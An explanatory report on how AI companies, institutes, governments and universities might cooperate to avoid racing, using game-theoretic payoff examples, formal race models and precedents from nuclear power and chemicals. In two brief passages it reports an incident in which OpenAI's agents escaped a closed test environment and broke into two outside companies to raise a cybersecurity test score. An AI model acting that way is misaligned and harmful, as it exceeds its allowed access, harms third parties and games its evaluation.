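# Collaboration among AI companies, research institutes, governments and universities as a safeguard against racing

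## Why AI companies race and what cooperation would have to change

Cooperation on AI safety means organisations that build, study or govern artificial intelligence working together to keep commercial rivalry from eroding precautions. It ranges from sharing warnings and testing one another's models to running joint laboratories and agreeing to limit the pace of development. The central participants are frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Racing means advancing capabilities as fast as possible because a rival might get there first. It becomes a race to the bottom if competition pushes every company's spending on safety below what all of them would prefer.

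*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, argued that rival AI companies should cooperate to avoid racing. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies took up the argument by signing a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. According to the text reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for one immediately. They said these tools were needed because every company and every country faces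 "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

### What each participant can supply

AI companies have the models and the engineers who understand them, and they decide what to train and when to release it. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) says they could, in theory, slow down at any time. But a company cannot force its rivals to do the same, and outsiders have reason to discount what it says about its own safety work because it has a product to sell.

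Independent research institutes can help mainly by verifying from outside that each party is doing what it agreed to do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, and named METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as an example. However, an institute cannot penalize the violations it finds, and it depends on the companies for access. Its independence can also be challenged. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, has questioned METR's independence, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

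Governments can compel companies to act. Amodei has argued that voluntary steps need to be accompanied by government action that would "bind everyone", a phrase discussed by Lawfare, a website on law and national security. OpenAI made a similar argument in June 2026, when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted its view that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must settle the rules. Governments can also negotiate with one another and clarify whether competition law lets rivals talk about safety at all. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thought that doubt about this might deter even plainly useful collaboration.

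Universities usually lack both the computing power to train a frontier model and inside knowledge of the newest ones. But their researchers can spend years on a question that no product launch depends on, and publish an answer that every company is free to use. Universities also train many of the people whom companies, institutes and ministries hire.

### Two companies, four outcomes

Two companies are working on similar systems, and each can either be careful or race. For Askell and colleagues, being careful means maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety. Here it also includes delaying a release that fails its tests. The invented numbers below rate each outcome for each company, counting everything it cares about, from profit and reputation to the harm it would rather not cause. Higher is better, and Company A's result comes first.

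| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 2 | 3, 3 |

If A expects B to be careful, A gets 6 by being careful too and 8 by racing. If A expects B to race, A gets 2 by being careful and 3 by racing. So A races either way. B reasons the same way, and both end up with 3 when they could have had 6. This is a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all cooperated but each gains by not cooperating. Game theorists call this version the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the name to the AI companies in July 2026. Neither company has to be reckless for this to happen, and both may sincerely want the outcome in which each gets 6.

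The gap between 8 and 2 is the value of being first. A company in the lead can win customers who then find it hard to switch, and it can secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before others do. By 2026 investors also had a lot at stake. Axios put the share of the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40 percent, and reported that American labs and policymakers feared losing the lead to China.

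Nobody has measured these payoffs, and the problem could be milder than the example. Askell and colleagues concede that companies entering a market late often do better than the pioneers, because they can use the leader's research and know more about what buyers want. If that held for AI, the lone racer's payoff of 8 would shrink, perhaps below 6. They describe their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios, but later events have made that pessimism more plausible. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. If so, a lead in AI is worth more than a lead in ordinary software, because it helps a company gain the next one.

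### What would make care the better choice

Company A does not know what B will do. Let p be the probability, in A's estimation, that B will be careful. On average, A then does better by being careful only if

p × 6 + (1 − p) × 2 > p × 8 + (1 − p) × 3

The left side comes to 2 + 4p and the right side to 3 + 5p, so racing is better for A by 1 + p, whatever the value of p. Trust makes the problem slightly worse, because the more certain A is that B will hold back, the more A gains by racing. Goodwill and statements of shared concern cannot fix payoffs like these.

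Suppose that large customers refuse to buy from a company that skips safety tests its rival has run, and that this lowers a lone racer's payoff from 8 to 5. If both companies race, customers have no safer company to buy from, so each still gets 3. A now prefers care if B is careful, 6 against 5, but still prefers racing if B races, 3 against 2. Care is the better choice for A when p, the probability that B is careful, is above one half. Mutual care and mutual racing are both stable, and which one the companies reach depends on what each expects of the other.

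If a law took three points from every company that races, whether or not its rival does, racing would earn A 5 instead of 8 when B is careful, and 0 instead of 3 when B races. Being careful would still earn A 6 and 2 in those cases, so it would be the better choice whatever B does. A would not need to trust B, but it would need to trust the government to catch companies that race, which is a lot to expect in AI.

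Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to one number in the example. The table below starts from the customers' boycott, where A needs to think there is more than a 50 percent chance that B will be careful, and changes one number at a time.

| Condition | Number that changes | Example | Confidence in B that A needs |
|---|---|---|---|
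| High trust | The chance that the rival is careful (p) | 40% to 60% | Above 50%, which A now has |
| Shared upside | Payoff when both are careful | 6 to 7 | Above 33% |
| Low exposure | Payoff to a careful company whose rival races | 2 to 2.5 | Above 33% |
| Low advantage | Payoff to a company that races alone | 5 to 4 | Above 33% |
| Shared downside | Payoff when both race | 3 to 2.5 | Above 33% |

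OpenAI's plain-language companion to the paper, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), gives everyday examples of several of these factors. Lead-free solder is an example of low exposure. Once the European Union required it in electronics, manufacturers that complied had little to fear from those that did not, because noncompliant manufacturers could not sell there. USB connectors are an example of low advantage, since a plug that departs from the standard fits almost nothing. Nuclear power is an example of shared downside, and American operators set up a common inspectorate after the accident at Three Mile Island. Companies can build trust by publishing what they spend on safety or by working out tests together, and early standards can increase the shared upside if they prevent accidents that would otherwise hurt everyone.

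Fear of a shared disaster, on its own, does only a limited amount to prevent racing. If mutual racing in the original example were much worse, worth 1 instead of 3, A would prefer to be careful if B races (2 against 1), but would still prefer to race if B is careful (8 against 6). Each company would hope that the other gives way, and would have a motive to look as if it never will itself. Warnings of catastrophe therefore have to be combined with something that lowers the reward for racing while the other company is careful.

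Repetition helps more, because companies release models year after year and a rival that sees A race can race in the next round. Racing alone earns A 8 points instead of 6 in one round, but every later round of mutual racing earns it three points fewer than mutual cooperation would. The threat of retaliation works only if the rival can see what A is doing, which is why verification matters. In June 2026, Anthropic made its own cooperation conditional on verification. Lawfare quoted it as writing that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". However, Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that if progress is fast enough, the race comes to resemble a single round, with no later rounds in which to retaliate. AI systems that speed up AI research make this more likely.

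### Which competition to keep

A price war is also a collective action problem for sellers. They would all earn more if they all kept prices high, but each gains by cutting its own. Customers benefit when sellers fail to cooperate, and competition law exists partly to prevent such cooperation. Pollution has the same structure, but there the failure to cooperate is harmful, because the losses fall on neighbours who had no part in the sale. AI safety resembles pollution to the extent that the harm falls on outsiders, or on buyers who could not have known about the danger.

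Companies can therefore cooperate on safety and still compete over nearly everything else. Two companies can run the same tests before release while competing for customers on price and quality. Under the practical rule in Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024), rivals may work together on safety as long as they share nothing about prices or business plans.

Limits on pace are harder to place, because a more capable model is also a better product. But growth in the abilities of the most powerful models is distinct from innovation in general. A company that holds back its next large model can still make the current one cheaper and more reliable, or find new uses for it in medicine and engineering. Pacing, as Amodei describes it, lets training and technical progress continue while giving companies time to make each model safe and outsiders time to confirm that it is.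 Venkatesh Rao (2026) uses the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" for the optimistic version of this idea in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*.

Nobody has tested that hope. Delay also has a downside, and Amodei opens the case for slowing down with the example of a father who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If the model that a company holds back would have sped up such a cure, the delay harms some patients.

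### The case against cooperation

Some critics think that companies need no agreement. Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 that they were the frontier and could choose not to build superintelligence. He argued that product liability and market pressure already discipline them, and that they should stop asking for relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", as Constantin reported. The claim about liability and market pressure has a reasonable basis in economics. Buyers who know how safe a product is will pay less for a dangerous one, and a company that expects lawsuits and a ruined reputation will spend money to avoid them.

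The best evidence from inside the industry that competition can spread responsible practices comes from a supporter of pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice led them to choose Anthropic. Those companies, Amodei reports, then become much more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of their own company, and Amodei also admits that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". Amodei had been more pessimistic in January. In a passage that Lockwood excerpted and annotated, Amodei grants that research on steering models has some commercial benefit, but predicts that the intensity of the race will make safety work increasingly hard and concludes that only legislation can solve the problem.

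Other critics distrust the companies' motives. The former OpenAI executive Zack Kass said that the AI giants want "cartel-like policy" (Information Age, *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says*, 2026), and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have already sued over an alleged agreement to slow down. The suspicion is reasonable, because companies that agree on how fast anyone may advance are also agreeing not to overtake one another, and a costly safety rule is hardest on a newcomer with little revenue. Amodei answered in Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries hard to design proposals that slow the frontier companies themselves. This addresses the concern about newcomers better than the concern about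 overtaking, since a rule that slows all the leaders equally still protects each of them from the others.

Markets alone are not enough to keep AI development safe. In the payoff table, advising A to slow down while B races means advising it to accept a payoff of 2. Buyers can also punish only what they can see. Askell and colleagues point out that a customer cannot inspect a complex model for safety any more than an airline passenger can inspect aviation software, and that the developer may not know how safe it is either. Buyers could wait for accidents and learn from them, but some accidents may be too large to learn from. Many of the people at risk are not buyers at all. Customers' choices between products would not have prevented the incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which, Axios reported, its own agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into at least two outside companies,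 Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their score on a cybersecurity test.

Liability law covers some of these harms. Constantin noted that from 9 December 2026 the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person need not prove that the maker was careless. But a company can pay damages only up to what it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does least to deter the largest disasters. Drug makers also gain by reaching the market early. Askell and colleagues think drug makers most likely avoid a race to the bottom because regulation, liability and market pressure together have raised the minimum standard to a level most people accept.

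Someone still has to set such a common minimum standard. Brookings wants companies to help write the standards because they know most about the risks, but under supervision, with audits and penalties for those that fall short. A purely voluntary code has no enforcement, and it protects the public only as well as its least careful member does.

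## When rivals would slow down by choice: two formal models

A voluntary code needs no enforcement if every company that signs it does better by keeping it than by breaking it. The payoff example in the previous section showed that this can happen, but it assumed the payoffs and gave each company only two choices. Two formal models let companies choose how careful or how fast to be. Rivalry usually reduces safety in the older model, while in the newer one two firms that care only about profit sometimes hold back voluntarily. Both models use the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no company can gain by changing only its own.

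### One race, one choice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. The team then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

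A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities range from 0 to μ, so skill counts for more when μ is higher. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score, which matters a lot if μ is 1 and very little if μ is 20.

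Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning, as opposed to letting a rival win, is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. That costs it ε/n. Gain and cost balance at

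s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The formula shows why crowded races are dangerous. With more teams, each is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by being reckless.

Armstrong and colleagues solve two further cases, one where each team knows only its own capability and one where every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when μ = 2:

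| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity (e) between teams always improves safety, and adding teams usually reduces it. Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can also reduce safety. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. If all capabilities are public, the leader sees how close the runner-up is and cuts its safety to match. With a lead of Δ, it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, taking just enough risk to make the runner-up give up, so a narrow lead produces a very unsafe winner.

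There are exceptions. Extra teams make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. At μ = 5 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when skill matters little and enmity is low.

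The finding about knowledge also depends on how the race is decided. In this model, even the smallest lead guarantees a win. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) adds luck, so a slightly better team is only more likely to win. Public knowledge is then more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead still nearly guarantees a win. When luck matters more, openness mainly lets teams that are far apart in ability see the gap and compete less hard. AI development involves plenty of luck, so the 2013 result is a weak argument for secrecy.

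A bigger limitation is that each team chooses only once, so no team can respond when a rival cuts corners or slow down for a while to see whether others follow.

### Two firms that can respond

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each see what the other has done and can change their own speed at any time.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a₁, a₂ | Each firm's current speed, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) |
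| A₁, A₂ | Each firm's capability, which grows at its chosen speed |
| A | The capability frontier, the larger of A₁ and A₂ |
| X | The safety threshold, the highest capability that current safety knowledge and institutions can handle |
| g | The speed at which X rises, between 0 and 1 |
| D | A − X, the frontier's distance above the threshold |
| λ(D) | The hazard, or rate at which disaster strikes: zero while D is zero or less, positive above that, and never falling as D grows |
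| α | How strongly a firm's own capability raises its profit |
| β | How strongly its rival's capability lowers its profit |
| r | The discount rate, or how much less a firm values later profit |

A firm's profit at any moment is e^(αA_own − βA_rival), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance equally. Development itself costs nothing. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and it can happen during a pause if existing systems are above the threshold.

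Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategy profiles. In the racing profile, both firms go at speed 1 whatever happens. In the pacing profile, tied firms race below the threshold, move at speed g on it, pause if they are a little above it, and race if they are far above it. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader plays its best response, which might be to pause at once, race a little further and then pause, or never stop.

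Each profile then has to pass a strict test. A firm's plan may depend only on the current position, and neither firm may be able to gain by changing its plan from any position, even one the firms would never reach. The result depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold exactly as costly as the actual one does. There are three regions:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing passes the test and firms tied on the threshold cannot pace permanently.
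- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both profiles pass.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing passes and racing fails.

The lower cutoff comes from the payoff a firm can guarantee itself by racing. If it races while its rival paces, it sets the frontier, so it faces the same risk as if both were racing, and it earns at least as much because the rival is behind. A firm can therefore always get at least the payoff of joint racing, and it will not accept less in order to pace.

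The upper cutoff comes from the case of a leader whose rival never slows. Suppose the hazard is a constant h. For each unit of capability the leader gives up by staying on the threshold a little longer, it loses α in proportional profit and avoids h/(1 − g) of accumulated hazard. Once h is larger than (1 − g)α, even this leader gains by slowing for a while, so racing is no longer the best plan from every position.

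### A worked example

Let the hazard above the threshold be a constant h, with invented values α = 0.5, β = 0.3, r = 0.25 and g = 0.5. If the rates are yearly, h = 0.10 means roughly a 10 percent chance of disaster for each year spent above the threshold.

Two firms start tied on the threshold. If both pace, each firm's profit grows at g(α − β) = 0.10 a year, and the whole stream is worth

1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/(0.25 − 0.10) ≈ 6.67

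times current yearly profit. If both race, profit grows twice as fast, at α − β = 0.20 a year, but disaster may end it. That stream is worth

1/(r − α + β + h) = 1/(0.05 + h)

The two are equal at h = 0.10. Racing together is worth 10 at h = 0.05 but only 5 at h = 0.15.

This calculation compares joint payoffs, what each firm gets when both do the same thing. It cannot show what one firm would do against a rival that behaves differently, so the equilibrium cutoffs have to come from Fudenberg and Koh's theorem. With a constant hazard, the effective hazard is simply h, and the theorem gives:

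| Safety speed g | Value of joint pacing | Racing only | Both possible | Pacing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.67 | h below 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.25 | h above 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 10 | h below 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.125 | h above 0.125 |

The model's most hopeful result is that the joint break-even point equals the lower cutoff. Firms that see each other's moves immediately can therefore sustain pacing whenever both prefer it to racing. They don't face a prisoner's dilemma, because if one breaks away, the other starts racing before the first can build an unchallenged lead.

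Below h = 0.10 the firms also have no dilemma, but only because both gain from racing and neither counts any harm to outsiders. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be easier to keep at a safe pace if they counted some of society's losses.

When h is between 0.10 and 0.25, the firms may end up in either outcome. At h = 0.15, both would prefer the 6.67 from pacing to the 5 from racing, but a firm that expects its rival to race regardless will race too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, which uses different numbers, a leader facing such a rival would earn 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by pacing until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing at once, so it races even though the difference is small.

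Faster safety progress makes the technology safer and also leaves less to gain by racing, because it narrows the gap between safe growth and reckless growth. When g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, a hazard of 0.15, which previously allowed either outcome, rules out the racing profile. Safety research that both firms can use is therefore partly a way to stop the race.

Firms' willingness to pause also depends on how far safety lags at the start. Suppose h = 0.15, g = 0.5, and the tied firms are already above the threshold. Pausing holds their profits flat and leaves them exposed until safety catches up. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that they will pause only if this takes less than about 1.3 years. Calls to slow down usually start from the belief that safety is already behind, so a long delay before acting could leave firms unwilling to pause at all.

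### What hidden models change

All of this assumes that each firm sees the other's capabilities immediately. But AI companies use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between building a model and releasing it, and the rival learns of the model only when it is released.

A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing goes undetected for a lag L. By the time its rival responds, it has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if both race afterwards. In the worked example with h = 0.15, pacing survives lags of up to about 2.4 years. A firm that cheats for that long then earns about 42 percent more than it would in an even race, until a disaster occurs. At h = 0.20, pacing survives lags of up to about 5.9 years, because the firm has more to fear from the race it would start. Pacing fails with any lag at h = 0.10 and survives any lag at h = 0.25 or above.

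Those seemingly generous limits come from invented numbers and assume that a model creates no danger until its release. That assumption is hard to accept after agents escaped OpenAI's closed test environment in July 2026. The finding that shorter lags make cheating less attractive is more reliable than the size of the limits. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a firm could shorten the lags by letting an evaluator such as METR track its internal progress.

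Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing rivals' capabilities can raise the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh found that hiding capabilities raises it. The results are compatible because firms use the information differently in the two models. In the 2013 model, a team learns how strong its rivals are and then makes a single choice, so if the race is close, it can respond only by cutting its own safety. In the 2026 model, each firm keeps watching the other and can retaliate, so openness discourages cheating.

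Openness can still do harm, however, even with repeated responses. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. If news of a stop travels very slowly, both firms may race until disaster. If it travels quickly, each is tempted to let the other stop first, since it loses little by waiting for confirmation. When the firms only partly trust each other to be rational, a modest improvement in monitoring can destroy an equilibrium in which both stop early, and only a further improvement restores it.

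Safety warnings have a similar drawback. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a company that finds a dangerous ability in its own system. A warning lets others prepare defences, but it is also a sign that the company is ahead, so a rival may speed up. Companies with valuable leads therefore stay silent more often. Rewards for reporting bring more warnings but, under a wide range of conditions, make each one more likely to cause a rival to speed up. Voluntary warnings still reduce the expected risk if the company's only reason to give them is to prevent a disaster that would harm it too.

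### How well the assumptions hold

In the main 2026 model, both firms know where the threshold X is and how fast it rises. Real companies know neither, and they disagree about the hazard. In the worked example, a firm that believes h is 0.05 expects at least 10 from racing, whatever its rival does, and only 6.67 from pacing. It will race even if its rival believes h is 0.20, so the less worried firm decides the outcome.

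*Racing to Ruin* shows that firms may hold back even without a known threshold. In its model, disaster strikes as if development had crossed a hidden threshold, and stopping removes any further risk. Firms that observe each other perfectly still stop at or before a calculable point, provided the hazard eventually outweighs the profit from continuing. But they run some risk before they stop, unlike firms that keep to a known threshold.

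The assumption that safety work raises X at a fixed speed is also doubtful. If racing companies pull people away from safety work, X rises more slowly and racing is worse than the model implies. A pause would also slow the rise in X if safety researchers need newer models to study.

Both models assume that a disaster hurts every competitor. In *Racing to the Precipice* it is equally bad for all, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, and in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* it ends both firms' profits. A smaller accident might hurt mainly the company that caused it and bring its rival new customers. The rival would then have less reason to avoid a race.

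The prospect of a shared disaster does not always restrain companies either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which no catastrophe, however large, deters them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the economist Wioletta Dziuda explains that a firm suffers from the catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. Fear of disaster changes a firm's behaviour only if it thinks slowing down makes disaster less likely.

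There is a little evidence from real people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a race where a safe move advanced them 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5. Unsafe moves also raised the risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Participants were no more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60. They were more likely to play unsafe if their opponent had just done so, and there was weaker evidence that falling behind had the same effect.

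A theory of mutual response would predict the copying. The indifference to risk fits poorly with a model in which a higher hazard makes firms hold back. But each player risked only their own setback, so the experiment did not test the risk of a shared disaster. The patterns in how players reacted also came from exploratory analysis.

The assumption that there are only two firms is probably the weakest, since more than two companies work at the frontier. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, explains that each laboratory gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only its share of the added danger, and that this share shrinks as more laboratories join. In Gan's scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing laboratories, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures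 Project and fitted the model to it. The figures are therefore not forecasts, and the differences between them are more informative than their levels.

One company's restraint also achieves little when it has several rivals. If one of three laboratories slows to the pace that would be best for all three, the other two cut the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would bring.

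Fudenberg and Koh, however, observe in *Racing to Ruin* that their argument for stopping extends to any number of firms if each sees every stop immediately. A larger group can therefore still hold back together, but each firm must be able to see when any other stops, which gets harder with every firm added.

Neither model allows new competitors to enter. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a critical number of firms, companies keep racing even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. New entrants could push an industry past that number.

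In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a newcomer does no harm while it is behind the frontier, where the pacing profile already has the follower racing. It becomes a problem when it catches up and must be persuaded to slow down too. A pause lets it catch up sooner, because it can copy the leaders' published work and buy computing power that keeps improving. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out this effect for two countries. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has just paused. After both sides have kept the pause for two years, closing the same gap would take the follower less than six months.

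## Four earlier industries that cooperated: nuclear power, chemicals, chips and cars

In theory, companies can keep one another acting safely if each sees what the others are doing and loses something by cheating. Four American industries have tried to cooperate on safety or research, with very different results. Nuclear operators inspected one another's plants, chemical manufacturers adopted a common code, chipmakers paid for a joint research centre, and carmakers pooled their work on pollution controls.

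### Nuclear power

In 1979 a reactor core at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania partly melted. That October a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and in December the companies that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every operator joined, and by 2007 none had left, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

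The operators had a selfish reason to do this. The Oil Spill Commission, which studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for offshore drilling, noted that the reaction to Three Mile Island had kept the whole industry from expanding in the United States for more than three decades. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the commission's conclusion that an industry's reputation, and perhaps its viability, "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members". The commentator Devanney adds that the operators also had a financial motive, because the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear accident liability, in effect made them one another's insurers.

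INPO inspects each site about every two years with a team of around 20 people. Roughly a third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. The team studies the plant's data for two weeks, spends two weeks on site, and takes another week or two to write up and review its findings. Its standards often go beyond what the law requires. Visiting engineers take ideas back to their own utilities. In 2006, the industry lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments.

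The plant then receives a numerical rating. The rating is not public, but the people whose opinion matters most to a utility's chief executive see it. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* describes a conference of utility chief executives where all plants receive grades.

If an executive ignores a bad grade, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the utility's chief executive and then to its board. If that fails, INPO can suspend the utility's membership, which would limit the utility's ability to get insurance. INPO had never needed to do this by 2007. The industry's collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), reads INPO's inspection reports. Captive International (2019) reported that NEIL provides essentially all the property insurance for American nuclear plants and can charge members an extra ten times their annual premium. Each utility therefore has a financial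 interest in the others running their plants carefully.

The utilities also answer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that oversees reactor safety. INPO normally shares its findings only with the plant. But *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) notes that INPO twice chose to show its assessment to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

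INPO's figures show a large improvement over its first 28 years:

| | Early 1980s | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of potential output that a typical plant produced | 63% | Above 91% |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns a year | 6 at a typical plant | None at most plants |
| Workers' collective radiation dose | – | One seventh of the 1980s level |
| Industrial accident rate | – | One seventh of the 1980s level |

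It is impossible to tell how much of this improvement INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there are no outsiders to compare with the members, and the NRC and the insurers were inspecting the same plants. A utility also earns more from a reactor that runs 91 percent of the time than from one that runs 63 percent, so some of the improvement would probably have come anyway. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, gave the utilities' own teams most of the credit in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). The figures also count fairly common problems, so a drop in them is only indirect evidence about the risk of a meltdown.

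Still, Joseph Rees concluded in a detailed 1994 study that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox, who cite the study, point out that INPO was helped by having few members and by regulation that limited economic competition between them. When utilities later began to compete in some areas, they continued to share safety information through INPO but kept data on costs and power marketing private. So competition does not have to end this kind of cooperation, although these utilities had cooperated for years before they faced much competition.

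### Chemicals

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14 percent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30 percent a decade earlier, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output, adopted a program called Responsible Care and required every member to take part.

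Responsible Care consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes listed practices for companies to follow but set no pollution targets. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", and King and Lenox observe that a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress annually and submitted a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report, and the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

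To test whether membership made a difference, King and Lenox used the federal government's Toxic Release Inventory, which records what factories emit each year. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, including years before and after the program began. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous each is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

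Large plants emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox therefore estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. They averaged the scores of each company's plants and compared how fast members and non-members improved.

Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than similar non-members when the program began, and afterwards they improved more slowly. The second finding is less certain, because the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for all the fixed differences between companies. However, that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. There was no sign that the program made its members better, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that it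 made them worse.

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the program would have looked like a success without the comparison. The industry as a whole improved faster after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped indirectly, by drawing public attention to the companies that had not joined.

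The study's models explain only a small part of the variation in companies' improvement, and Responsible Care members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. The study also did not measure accidents, worker safety or what members did to improve their suppliers, and the program could have worked better in those areas.

King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties. A member of the association's board called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Without penalties, a company with a poor record can join to hide it (adverse selection), and a member can adopt the code on paper but skip the costly part (moral hazard). Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds free riding, where a company enjoys the industry's better reputation while others do the work. A common code can also make matters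 worse by making careful and careless companies look alike from outside.

The program's purpose may also have been part of the problem. The association was protecting the industry's reputation, which it could do by influencing public opinion as well as by cutting pollution.

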